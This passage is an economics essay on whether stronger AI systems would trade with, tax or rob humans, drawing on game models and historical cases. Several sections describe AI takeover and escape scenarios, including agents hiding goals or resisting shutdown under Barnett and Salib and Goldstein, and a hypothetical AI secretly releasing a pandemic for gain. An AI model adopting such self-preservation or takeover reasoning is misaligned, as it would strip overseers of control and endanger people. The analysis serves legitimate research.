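Thompson also considers a system that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests, following Ronald Coase's 1960 argument about such harms, that people could pay it to stop and would try harder to find a way when the harm was greater. But they would need to own something the system wants, and a self-sufficient system wants little. Nobody could enforce the bargain either, and the system might threaten further harm to get more payment.

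The outcome Thompson calls avoiding catastrophe can still be very bad. He argues that a patient AI system that enslaved humans would provide them with food, healthcare and education if these raised output. That argument doesn't cover people who won't produce more than their keep. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Thompson cites for the conventional view of the danger, warns that humans could end up permanently disempowered. People who hand over 6 of every 10 units they produce to a ruler they can't resist already fit that description, even if they can choose among several such rulers.

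### Payment before production

In the last game, Thompson imagines many strong systems, each with such a weak hold on the zinc that it expects only one chance to take it. Such a system has no reason to skim, because it doesn't expect to return. Thompson proposes that the humans' protection comes from the fact that nobody can steal zinc that humans haven't yet made.

The humans move first. They can produce a lot, in which case the system steals it, or only enough to live on. In the second case the system chooses between three things:

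- stealing the little there is, worth 1, say
- ignoring the humans and using its time elsewhere, worth I = 3
- paying now for zinc that the humans will make later, a trade worth E = 5 at the time of delivery.

Write β for the discount factor over the wait for delivery. Paying in advance is worth βE today, so the system pays when

β ≥ I/E,

which is 0.6 here. At 0.8 the advance is worth 4 to the system and it pays. At 0.5 it is worth 2.5, and the system ignores the humans, who stay poor but keep what they have. Quick delivery helps, because a shorter wait brings β closer to 1.

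If the system pays, the humans get E_h, Thompson's symbol for their gain from ordinary trade, which is the highest human payoff in the paper. Humans therefore do better with a patient system that meets them once than with a patient ruler who taxes them forever. Thompson still ranks this as the worst of his worlds, perhaps because people have to live at subsistence until someone pays.

Leeson developed the idea to explain trade in west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Caravans, most often of about 70 or 80 people, came from the coast to buy ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of guns and could leave quickly, while the villages stayed where they were. No state governed dealings between them. Even so, legitimate exports from the remote interior through Angola reached nearly $4 million a year by the end of the century.

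According to Leeson, villagers kept little on hand and left the ivory, wax and rubber in the forest until a trader had paid for them. The German traveler Paul Pogge reported that traders sometimes waited months or years for delivery. They usually paid in cloth, alcohol and tobacco, which the villagers used up quickly, so the traders couldn't take them back by force.

The credit also gave the traders a reason to protect the villagers. A caravan that had paid in advance would lose what it was owed if another caravan robbed or killed its debtors. Leeson argues that creditors punished anyone who wronged their debtors. He cites a case in which chiefs and traders from Bihe had three caravans plundered and many men killed over a business quarrel.

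Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of about twenty European travelers, many of them traders. The travelers rarely mention such credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a major part of the trade, and often mention it after the abolition of the Angolan slave trade in 1836 and of slavery in 1858. This timing fits his account, because a village could leave rubber in the forest but couldn't put its people out of reach. Still, traders may have paid in advance simply because elephant hunters needed supplies for a long hunt. Credit also didn't end robbery. One traveler, Verney Cameron, wrote that caravans lived by plunder where people had no guns.

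Where wealth lay in people and cattle, villages remained worth robbing. If W, the value of what a caravan could seize on the spot, is more than the caravan could earn by staying at home, the caravan trades on credit only when its discount factor β is above W/E. If E is 5 and W is 4, the threshold is 0.8, and if W is above 5, the caravan always robs. These villages demanded tribute before trading. A patient caravan would pay up to βE − W, and Leeson interprets the payment as a premium that helped cover losses to impatient caravans, which paid nothing and robbed the village.

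Modern humans are more like those villages than like rubber gatherers. Much of what we own is land, buildings and equipment, which already exist and we can't withhold until someone pays.

The model also leaves out the cost of the work. Suppose a system pays 6 in advance for zinc that costs the humans 2 to make. They keep 4 if they deliver, and if they default they keep 6 less whatever the system can seize. Because they deliberately hold very little to avoid theft, the system might seize only 1, and defaulting would leave them with 5. Strong lenders do have other ways of collecting. One trader took ten men and ten goats from a chief who couldn't repay him. A powerful AI system could presumably collect its debts too, so humans would be able to make believable promises, but they could be seized if they failed to keep them.

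Payment in advance lets rivalry work much as it does between ordinary buyers. Leeson notes that a caravan with a local monopoly could pay villagers barely more than they would get without trade. Villagers with other customers could hold out for more. Cameron complained that some people had so much cloth from trade with the coast that they would sell him nothing, or only at prices he couldn't afford.

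Suppose the zinc is worth 10 to a system on delivery, β is 0.8, and ignoring the humans is worth 3. The system will then advance up to 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5. If the work costs the humans 2, a lone system can offer just over 2, while two systems bidding against each other would push the advance toward 5. Adding bidders helps here because there is nothing worth stealing. It didn't help the owner of an existing plot, whom a buyer would rob once the price got too high.

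All of this works only if the strong party can't produce the goods itself or force the weak to produce them. The caravans depended on people who knew where the elephants were, and Leeson treats credit as cheaper for the caravans than conquering and governing the villages. An AI system might be able to dig its own zinc, or govern a mining town at very little cost, and then humans would gain nothing by leaving the zinc in the ground.

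## The view that AI systems would keep property rules for their own sake

In Thompson's models, humans keep something because AI systems want what humans produce. Other writers think that even humans who produce nothing could keep what they own. They expect AI systems to own property too, and each system to want a rule against seizing it, because any of them could be the next victim. A rule that covers every owner would cover humans as well. The systems would uphold the rule themselves, so it wouldn't require a government stronger than they are.

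### A country to retire to

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson asks what people should want from future robots, by which he means AI systems of all kinds. His students wanted them weak and easy to kill. Experts he met at a workshop thought it most important that robots have the right values. Hanson compares the question to choosing a country to retire in. People would look for inhabitants they like, low prices and little danger of robbery, and few would choose by reading surveys of the inhabitants' values. Because retirees have few skills to sell, it matters most to them that the locals obey the law well enough to respect property.

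Hanson expects humans to be in the position of retirees once robots are vastly more capable than people. He thinks humans could then live comfortably on what they own, if robots keep the peace with humans using the same law they use among themselves.

This assumes that the robots will have such a law and apply it to people with nothing to offer. Some who share Hanson's view suggest that AI systems would do so because newer ones will outclass them too, and a system that helps rob the obsolete sets a precedent for its own successors to rob it. Pensions work in a similar way when workers pay for the retired and expect the next generation to pay for them. But a system that expects to keep improving itself, and so never to become obsolete, doesn't have this reason to hold back.

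In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett discusses an earlier period. He expects AI agents with their own goals to appear before any of them could take over the world. As long as their owners can modify them or shut them down, these agents have reason to hide their goals or escape. Barnett would let them own property and make contracts instead. His example is a system about as capable as a human that wants only to make paperclips. If it stole or committed fraud, humans might deactivate it, and then it would make no more paperclips. If it may own property, it can earn money and buy paperclips openly.

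A commenter replied that such a system might do better still by owning property and also breaking the law in secret. In the commenter's example, a system expects to double its wealth by releasing a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught and losing everything. On average it would end up with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth, so it goes ahead. The authorities would have to catch such systems at least half the time to remove the incentive. Barnett concedes that his argument doesn't cover systems that value theft for its own sake, which he expects to be few. The commenter's system isn't one of them, because it would release the pandemic only to make more paperclips.

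### Why the other states don't seize Alaska

Guive Assadi's essay *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, gives the fullest account of why strong owners would respect the property of weak ones. He asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize the wealth of Alaska, which he estimates at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The law forbids it, but the other 49 states could amend the constitution, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi accepts that part of the explanation is that many Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that seizing everything in Alaska would destroy trust in property everywhere and cause an economic disaster.

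The gain would also be small. If the other Americans shared $1 trillion equally, each would get about $3,000, which is little compensation for the worry that their own state could be next. It's unclear from this example how much of the restraint comes from that worry, though, because Alaskans also have relatives, business partners and fellow citizens in the other states. Humans might have none of these among AI systems.

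Assadi supports his claim about economic disaster with the example of Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and banned private trade. Production collapsed, and Lenin abandoned the policy within a few years. Russia was also in a civil war, so expropriation can't be blamed for the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also threatened nearly every owner at once, whereas AI systems might hope to rob humans without alarming anyone else.

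### The choice as a game

A small example shows how much depends on that alarm. Suppose ten equally strong AI systems each own 100 units of wealth, and humans, who can't resist, own 200 in total. A system that invests its 100 has 110 after one period. It can instead keep its wealth safe by hiding it, but then it earns nothing. No single system can rob the humans, but most of the systems together could, and if all ten join in, each gets 20.

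After a seizure, each system has to estimate the chance q that the others will rob it next. Investing now gives it 110(1 − q) on average, and hiding its wealth gives it 100, so it invests only if q is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. If all ten systems estimate a higher chance, they stop investing, and each loses an income of 10 in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.95, that loss is worth 190 today, much more than the 20 it gained from the seizure. Robbing the humans would be profitable only for systems with a discount factor below two thirds.

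If q is only 5 percent, the systems keep investing. Each risks losing its wealth but is also likely to get a share when the others rob someone else. Among equals, these gains and losses cancel, so each system keeps its 20 on average. Fear therefore protects humans only if it stops owners from investing or makes them waste resources on guarding what they have. Assadi makes the related point that even an owner whom nobody robs will find little to buy, because everyone else has stopped working and investing.

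Now suppose that an attempted seizure fails unless most systems join, and that the others fine a system 15 for trying. Suppose also that a seizure would make the systems afraid enough to stop investing. The table shows what one system would gain or lose compared with a world in which nobody seizes anything.

| One system's choice | Most others respect all claims | Most others join the seizure |
|---|---|---|
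| Respect all claims | 0 | −190 |
| Join the seizure | −15 | −170 |

A system that expects the others to respect all claims does best to respect them too. If it expects the others to join a seizure, it does best to join, because it will lose the 190 either way and joining gains it the 20. Both outcomes are therefore stable, although every system prefers the one without a seizure. Economists call this a coordination game.

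In such a game, parties often settle on a focal point, a rule that many follow because each expects the others to. Assadi thinks the security of property is a rule of this kind. It doesn't require the owners to like each other, to be equally strong or even to trade. If AI systems already hold property under human law, they already know a rule they could follow and have something to lose if it fails.

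If the systems were sure that a seizure would stop at humans, none of them would be afraid, q would be about zero, and the entries in the right-hand column would be 0 and 20 instead of −190 and −170. Critics think AI systems could easily agree on a rule that protects only AI systems. Assadi replies that most natural dividing lines don't lead to war and that alliances would probably include both humans and AI systems.

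### Peace through repeated trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also argue that the law should let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. But they expect peace to come from trade between AI systems and humans, which requires humans to have something to sell.

They begin with present law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and the police would back the company. A capable system therefore has reason to resist. In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and AI systems can each ignore the other side or attack it, where attacking means trying to disempower it for good. Their illustrative payoffs are:

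| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring the humans. If humans ignore the AI systems, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the humans. Humans face the same choice, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Threatening AI systems with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

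A right not to be deleted may not solve this. Salib and Goldstein suppose that such a right would give AI systems 1,500 if they obeyed humans who exploited them, and leave the humans with 3,500. Both sides would then prefer this to their alternatives. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be only 3,999 to divide. That isn't enough, because AI systems need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone. Humans could also withdraw the right later, since every improvement in the systems' treatment leaves humans with less.

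A treaty in which both sides promise not to attack would fail too, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Small contracts don't have this problem. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and if either side broke the deal, a court could make that side pay damages. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an honest deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals each side has 5,001, more than it could get from a successful attack.

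They leave out discounting and say that including it would, in general, just mean that more deals are needed. That isn't quite right, because a party with a discount factor of δ from one deal to the next values even an endless series of deals at only

3/(1 − δ).

This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994, so the deals must be frequent. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, a little over 80 deals a year would be enough, which seems easy for a whole economy. Both sides must also expect to keep trading with no known end. If they knew which deal would be the last, each would want to attack just before it, and then even earlier, to avoid being attacked first.

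Even with contracts, an AI system that expects an attack should attack first, because that gives it a payoff of 1,000 rather than nothing. War and peace are therefore both stable, as they were in the property game. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help here too, by showing AI systems that humans intend to cooperate.

There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are about people whose work had value to each other.

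AI systems might not value human work. Salib and Goldstein expect that AI systems will probably surpass humans at every useful task, and they rely on comparative advantage to keep trade going. Their example is a system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is limited by computer chips, it might pay humans to maintain its servers so that its chips can keep looking for primes. But if it is limited by energy, it would do the maintenance more efficiently itself and seize the power supply, because humans need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights wouldn't protect humans in that case.

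Assadi's argument doesn't depend on human work having any value. In the property game, humans did nothing except own 200, and the systems left them alone because robbing them would have frightened other owners. He also sees a benefit that Salib and Goldstein leave out because they take the systems' goals as given. If AI systems could keep their wages, a company could recover the cost of training one only if the system wanted to pay it back, so companies would have a commercial reason to give their systems goals closer to human ones.

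### Groups that kept order without courts

People have sometimes upheld property and contracts without much help from a state. The economic historian Avner Greif studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and whose letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. A merchant often sent goods to an agent abroad who could steal the proceeds. Greif argues that the merchants hired agents from within their own group, wrote to each other about cheats, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated any of them.

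Suppose an agent earns 2 a year more working for a merchant than he could in other work, and has a chance to steal 15. If only that merchant refuses to hire him again, he soon finds another and loses perhaps a year's extra pay. If every merchant refuses, he loses 2 in every later year, which is worth 18 at a discount factor of 0.9, so he stays honest.

The merchants who hadn't lost anything also had a selfish reason to join the boycott. An agent whom others refuse to hire has less to lose by cheating again, so a merchant would have to pay him more than someone else to keep him honest. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie have argued that the traders' letters show that they also used courts, and that the evidence for a collective boycott is thin. Greif disputes their reading.

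Merchant guilds are closer to the AI case because they dealt with someone much stronger. A medieval ruler could seize a foreign merchant's goods and lose little if only that merchant stopped coming. Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued in 1994 that merchants needed an organization that could call a boycott and enforce it on its members. Without enforcement, the ruler could offer good terms to anyone willing to break the boycott. When the Hanseatic League, an association of German trading towns, banned trade with Flanders in 1358, it threatened to expel any town that disobeyed. The merchants got the privileges they wanted about two years later.

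In *Order Without Law* (1991), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson described ranchers in Shasta County, California, whose cattle sometimes strayed onto their neighbors' land. The neighbors rarely sued and often didn't know what the law said. They kept a rough count of favors and damage over the years, and gossiped about people who didn't do their share. This worked because they expected to be neighbors for a long time and knew how everyone behaved. But they also lived in a state that would have punished violence between them.

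In each of these cases people dealt with each other repeatedly, found out who had cheated and could shut the cheats out. AI systems might spread such news faster than the Maghribi traders did by letter. But shutting out a system that has cheated works only if that system needs the others. Salib and Goldstein think informal rules suit small communities like those Ellickson studied, and that an economy full of AI systems will be too large and impersonal for them. They also point out that judges and police follow written law, so humans can't expect helpful rules to emerge on their own when they need them.

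### Conditions for the rule to hold

Assadi says his argument works only if AI systems would lose more than they gained by switching to a different rule. A single system that can defeat everyone else has no other owners to worry about. If the property game had only one system, that system would take all 200 and lose nothing afterwards.

His argument therefore depends on AI developing slowly enough that no system pulls far ahead. A fast takeoff could happen if AI systems improved their own software and each improvement sped up the next. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates, and if it is below 1, progress fizzles out. He puts the chance that r has recently been above 1 at perhaps 50 percent, based on very noisy estimates. But during a fast takeoff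 there would be no time to make many more chips, and AI systems would have to generate all their own training data, so he thinks the chance of one is only 5 to 10 percent. Barnett's proposal also depends on timing, since it would give AI agents legal rights while they are still too weak to take over.

In a slow takeoff, AI systems would surpass humans at some jobs long before others, because their mix of skills differs from ours. Assadi expects a long period in which humans and AI systems work in the same organizations and own things under the same law. By the time human work has no value, AI systems will depend on that law for their own property.

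The argument also requires the systems to be imperfect at cooperating. If they could all agree to rob the humans and be certain of stopping there, none would have reason to fear being robbed next. But they must cooperate well enough to punish a thief, and nobody knows whether real AI systems would cooperate well enough to do this but not well enough to rob humans safely.

Assadi gives two reasons why even fully rational parties can fail to reach an agreement. They may be unable to reveal their true strength without giving away an advantage, and they may be unable to bind themselves to keep their word. Some people expect AI systems to solve the second problem by showing each other their code, but Assadi doubts this because neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the systems themselves. The parties could also build a "treaty bot", an AI system that enforces their agreement, but one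 of them might secretly build in a weakness, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect the bot. Assadi expects AI systems to coordinate better than people do. But he thinks that as long as they have to predict each other's behavior from past behavior, they would be wary of any system that helped rob humans.

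## The view that one coercer is better than several

Some people would rather live under one coercer than several. They accept that competition among sellers helps buyers, but they think competition among thieves or rulers hurts the people subject to them. The American economist Mancur Olson developed the best-known version of this view after reading about 1920s China.

### Bandits who stay and bandits who leave

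Warlords controlled much of China at the time. They taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, also used his army to fight bandits and defeated a large roving band led by a man called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though the bandits soon moved on and he kept collecting taxes.

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, argues that it makes sense to prefer one stationary bandit to a series of roving ones. A roving bandit takes everything it finds, because it won't be back and the next band would take whatever it left. People who expect this produce very little. A stationary bandit returns every year, so it takes only part of what people produce and leaves them a reason to keep working. It also keeps other thieves out and forbids killing its subjects, because they pay its taxes.

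The encompassing interest that restrained Thompson's monopolist can also lead a selfish ruler to pay for public order. A ruler who takes a third of all income also gets a third of any increase, so the ruler keeps spending on order, roads and the like until another dollar would raise the country's income by less than three dollars. The subjects would be better off if the ruler spent more, but Olson thinks the gain over anarchy is often colossal.

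### One taker and two

Suppose people produce 100 when nobody taxes them and 100(1 − t) when someone takes a share t of what they make. A single ruler then collects

100 × t(1 − t),

which is largest when t is one half. Output is 50, the ruler collects 25 and the people keep 25. Greed alone stops the ruler there, because at a rate of 60 percent output would fall to 40 and the ruler would collect 24.

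Now suppose that two takers, say a corrupt official and a gang, each demand a share of the same people's output. If their shares are t₁ and t₂, output is 100(1 − t₁ − t₂), and the official collects

100 × t₁(1 − t₁ − t₂).

If the gang takes a share t₂, the official does best to set t₁ at (1 − t₂)/2. The same rule applies to the gang, so each is making its best choice given the other's only when both take a third. Output is then about 33, of which the official, the gang and the people each get about 11.

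Economists call this double marginalization, the excess charge that arises when several monopolists each add a margin to what the same customer pays. Each taker ignores how much its demand reduces the other's income. If the official cut its share to a quarter, output would rise to about 42, but the gang would get much of the benefit. The official would collect 10.4 instead of 11.1, and the gang would collect 13.9.

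With n takers, each takes a share of 1/(n + 1):

| Takers | Each takes | Output | Takers collect together | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 33% | 33 | 22 | 11 |
| 5 | 17% | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| 10 | 9% | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Unlike collusion between sellers, collusion between coercers also leaves their victims better off. If the official and the gang colluded, they would collect 25 instead of 22, and their victims would keep 25 instead of 11.

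Several coercers who take from the same people also have less reason to keep order than a single one does. Suppose a coercer must give up 1 unit of output to run a patrol that would raise production by 2.5 units. A single ruler who takes half of production gains 1.25 units, so it runs the patrol. Two coercers who each take a third gain only 0.83 units each, so neither will run the patrol alone.

All of this requires the takers to reach the same people. Thompson's rival systems each had their own area, so people could leave one for another. Whether several AI systems would be better or worse than one could therefore depend on whether a human can choose among them or has to pay all of them.

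The taker's other sources of income matter too. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a ruling majority whose members also earn a living in the market takes less from everyone else than an autocrat would. Suppose the majority earns a share m of the income that remains after tax, and also keeps all the revenue. In the example, its best tax rate is

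(1 − 2m)/(2 − 2m).

If m is zero, the rate is 50 percent, the same as the autocrat's. If m is one third, the rate falls to 25 percent, and if m is one half, the majority takes nothing, because any tax would reduce its earnings by more than the tax brought in. An AI system that earned most of its income in businesses that rely on human workers and customers might take less for the same reason. A system with a separate economy of its own machines would be closer to the autocrat.

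### Rulers who compete by force

Olson's ruler sets a tax rate, and its subjects can count on keeping the rest. Konrad and Skaperdas (2006), in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, doubt that people could count on this when nobody stands above the ruler. Soldiers who can keep bandits away can also rob the people they guard. Customers of an ordinary security firm can sue if it robs them. Without courts, a ruler's promise to take less than it could is hard to believe, so people spend time defending themselves against the ruler as well as bandits.

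*Proprietary Public Finance* (Skaperdas 2011) illustrates the model with a population of 100 who could produce 100 if nobody stole.

In anarchy, each producer divides their time between working and guarding. Guarding for a fraction x of the time protects the same fraction of the output, so the producer keeps x(1 − x). Producers keep the most when x is one half, making 0.5 each and keeping 0.25. People switch between producing and banditry until both get the same amount, which happens with 50 producers and 50 bandits and a total output of 25.

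Guards who work for everyone are more efficient. In the example, one guard for every four producers protects half of the producers' output, and the producers' own guarding protects the other half. A single ruler who hires 20 guards can therefore eliminate banditry. The other 80 people produce 40, but each keeps no more than before, because they can keep only what they can defend, and they defend themselves against the ruler exactly as they did against the bandits. Producers and guards still get 0.25 each, and the ruler collects the remaining 15.

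This profit attracts other would-be rulers, who fight over the producers. Producers can't leave, so a ruler gains nothing by offering them lower taxes. It gains territory by hiring warriors, and its share of the producers equals its share of the warriors, as in the contests described earlier. The number of rulers then has the following effect:

| Rulers | Producers | Guards | Warriors | Output | Rulers collect together |
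|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 15 |
| 2 | 57 | 14 | 29 | 29 | 4 |
| 3 | 52 | 13 | 35 | 26 | 1 |
| 4 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 0 |

With four rulers, profits are zero and nobody else wants to enter. Output is back at its level under anarchy, with guards and warriors replacing the bandits. Konrad and Skaperdas conclude that more competition in protection makes things worse.

The numbers in the table support this view for total output, but much less clearly for the producers, who get 0.25 in every row. The ruler keeps the gain. Olson's subjects do better under one ruler because they can trust it to take only half. Konrad and Skaperdas's subjects do no better because they have no such assurance. So anyone who prefers a single AI ruler for the sake of the humans under it has to explain why it would keep its promises.

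A more capable ruler can leave people worse off than bandits did. Suppose that guarding for a fraction x of the time protects only x² of the output from the ruler. Producers spend two thirds of their time on defense, and each keeps about 0.15 of what one person could make working full time. If the ruler also needs an elite corps of 20 people to control its guards, 72 producers make a total of 24, which is less than the 25 made under anarchy. AI systems would probably be far better than human bandits at taking what people produce, so this may be the more relevant case.

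The complete waste in the last row also requires that force be decisive, meaning that a small advantage in warriors wins a lot of territory. In Skaperdas's formula, if the decisiveness of force is 0.2 instead of 1, output stays above 34 no matter how many rulers enter.

It also requires cheap entry. If setting up cost a new ruler more than about 1.8, a small sum next to the 15 that the single ruler collects, a second ruler would not recover the cost and the first would remain alone. Monopoly might therefore be stable if building a powerful AI system stays expensive, although Skaperdas's calculation assumes that a newcomer fights on equal terms.

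The rulers could also stop fighting each other. In late medieval Genoa, the leading clans paid an outsider, the *podesta*, to keep order between them, and hired a new one every year so that he couldn't ally with one clan. If rulers could fix their borders permanently, they would need no warriors and output would return to 40. But the rulers would collect the extra 15, and each producer would still get 0.25.

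### Why people don't simply govern themselves

Producers would do best if they hired no ruler and protected each other. In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, even small groups that rely on voluntary contributions do better than they would under anarchy. But each member gives up everything they contribute and gets only a fraction of the benefit. With the numbers above, members of a group of two get about 0.35 each, and members of a group of ten get about 0.27. If the members could bind themselves to contribute what was best for the group, they would each have 0.39 at any group size.

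Groups therefore stay small, and small groups struggle to hold off rulers. With two rulers nearby, a self-governing group has to spend half its time on external defense. In a group of ten, this leaves each member with less than a third of what a ruler's subject gets, so nobody wants to join. Konrad and Skaperdas found no example in which such a group survived among competing rulers, though they don't claim to have proved it impossible.

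Skaperdas suggests two conditions under which a group might stay free. One is that the group is much more productive than its neighbors, like the late medieval Italian city-states, which grew rich on trade and specialized manufacturing. The other is that force is less decisive. This may have been true in the time of the early Sumerian city-states, but the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman legion probably made small free states harder to defend. Humans among stronger AI systems seem unlikely to meet the first condition. The second depends on whether defense takes fewer resources than attack.

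### When the product is harmful

Coercers often sell things as well. Buchanan (1972), in *Defense of Organized Crime*, argued that the public can be better off when criminals have some monopoly power. One reason is that a monopolist restricts output to keep its price up. This is an advantage if the product harms other people, though economists usually count it against monopoly.

Suppose a drug costs 20 a dose to make, and buyers want 100 − p doses at a price of p. Competing dealers sell 80 doses at 20 each. A single dealer maximizes profit by charging 60 and selling 40 doses. If each dose does 50 of harm to third parties, buyers gain 3,200 under competition and the harm is 4,000. Under monopoly, the buyers and the dealer gain 2,400 between them and the harm is 2,000. Competition is better only if a dose does less than 20 of harm.

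This reasoning doesn't extend to theft, because in the example with the official and the gang, a single taker collected more than the two did together. The reasoning could apply to AI systems that sell harmful things to willing customers, such as tools for breaking into computers. Third parties would be safer if a single system sold such tools at a high price.

Buchanan's other reason is that the police can watch a few large groups more cheaply than many small ones. This assumes that the large groups don't control the police. Sisk (1982), in *Police Corruption and Criminal Monopoly*, examined the case for monopoly in victimless crimes, given that police often act as suppliers to the criminals. Skaperdas (2001), in *The political economy of organized crime*, gives two examples of how far such ties can go. From the 1920s, the American Mafia could buy entire police departments. In 1996 Mexico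 put General Gutierrez Rebollo in charge of its campaign against drugs because people thought the army less corrupt than the police. He turned out to be on the payroll of the Juarez cartel, and his drug busts had targeted its rival in Tijuana.

### A ruler with no rival

The most obvious objection to living under one coercer is that people have nobody else to turn to. Historically, people's inability to leave helped make single rulers possible. Olson notes that the earliest states mostly arose on farmland surrounded by desert, mountains or sea, where the borders were easy to defend and defeated tribes had nowhere to go. Konrad and Skaperdas likewise assume that peasants cannot leave, which they think was true for most of history. But they accept that states today often compete for people who can move, and that some historians credit such competition with the rise of the West.

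Olson's explanation of how democracy began also counts against preferring a single coercer. After the English civil wars, no group was strong enough to defeat all the others, and their supporters were too scattered for the leaders to divide the country into small autocracies. Each leader's best remaining option was to share power, so they agreed on a Parliament that included them all, and on independent courts and a Bill of Rights to protect themselves from each other.

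Rival AI systems that ran on the same networks and served the same cities might also be unable to divide their territory. But the English settlement mainly protected groups that could have kept fighting. Olson thinks other people gained the vote later because existing voters found them useful and hard to suppress. Humans might be in the same position as these later voters, and would need something to bargain with.

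### A ruler in a hurry or with other aims

Olson's argument depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any property worth more than a year's taxes on it. Suppose a mill sells for 100 and brings in 10 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last five years gains more by seizing it, and one who expects to last twenty gains more by taxing it. Olson writes that a ruler with no reason to consider future output becomes a roving bandit, even without moving from place to place.

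The ruler can't solve this by promising restraint, because an absolute ruler can overrule any judge who tries to hold it to its word. Olson knew of no long unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property and contracts. He thought this was why people wished kings a long life and put up with hereditary succession, even though the king's son was almost never the most able candidate.

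As with Thompson's rival systems, the risk of losing territory makes a ruler less patient. This supports the case for a single coercer, but only if that coercer is secure. A lone AI system that didn't expect to last could still take everything at once.

In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), Tyler Cowen raises a different objection. Olson treats the ruler much like a profit-maximizing business, and Cowen says that Stalin and Mao did not behave that way. Olson did try to fit Stalin into his theory, arguing that Stalin's system took a larger share of national output for the regime's purposes than any other had, and that this made the Soviet Union a superpower. But a theory based on revenue can't explain much about a ruler who will give up revenue for something else. An AI system might have aims unrelated or only loosely related to human output, in which case its encompassing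 interest would not restrain it.

### A ruler that doesn't need its subjects

The encompassing interest depends on subjects producing more than they need to live. Olson observes that hunter-gatherers rarely kept slaves, because a captive couldn't produce enough extra food to make guarding them worthwhile. They also had little reason to conquer their neighbors. Having nothing to take can therefore protect people, as long as the stronger party doesn't want their land.

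Farming made people worth ruling. Olson compares the ruler to a rancher who protects his cattle and gives them water, but a rancher does this only while cattle are the best use of the land. As with Thompson's systems, even a patient ruler would clear people away once it could earn more from the land without them. In the first example, a single taker would do so once its machines could earn more than 25, and the two takers once theirs could earn more than 22, so a single ruler would tolerate people slightly longer.

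## When taking has been cheaper than buying

By the earlier arithmetic, whether a strong party buys or takes depends on its chance of success, the cost of force, the trade it would lose afterwards and the chance that a rival moves first. Three historical cases provide a rough test. In each, strong outsiders wanted something that a weaker people owned, and no higher authority governed both. The United States government mostly bought land from Native nations for about fifty years and then mostly fought for it. On the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, a Dutch company conquered the people whose nutmeg it had been trying to buy. In northern Canada, rival companies kept buying furs even while they were shooting at each other.

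### Land in the United States

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, asked why settlers and Native nations went to war more and more often, although both would have been better off reaching an agreement. In their model, each side first decides whether to press its claim to the land. If both do, they either exchange the land or fight over it. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, the core of the theory is that this choice depends on the relative costs of trading and fighting, so better weapons on one side make fighting more likely.

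Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to whoever holds it, the settlers would win a fight seven times in ten, and fighting would cost each side 10. Fighting is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to the settlers, so they would pay up to 40 for the land instead. Fighting is worth 30 − 10 = 20 to the owners, so they would accept any price above 20. Both sides therefore do better with a sale at any price between 20 and 40 than with a fight.

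This can go wrong if the sides disagree about who is stronger, or if the settlers don't pay for the war themselves:

| Situation | Most the settlers will pay | Least the owners will accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides judge strength correctly, settlers pay for the war | 40 | 20 | Sale |
| Owners think they would win 45% of the time, settlers pay for the war | 40 | 35 | Sale |
| Both sides judge strength correctly, taxpayers pay the settlers' costs | 30 | 20 | Sale, probably at a lower price |
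| Owners think they would win 45% of the time, taxpayers pay the settlers' costs | 30 | 35 | War |

The owners overestimate their chances equally in the second and fourth rows, but this causes a war only in the fourth. In general, the two sides fight when the gap between their estimates of the odds, multiplied by the value of the land, is larger than their combined losses from fighting. If somebody else pays for one side's army, a smaller misjudgment is enough to cause a war.

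Anderson and McChesney think that settlers who wanted Native land at first had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, but could lobby Washington to send soldiers once the country had a standing army. Anderson and McChesney add that a standing army creates a class of professional soldiers who gain from war even if the population as a whole loses.

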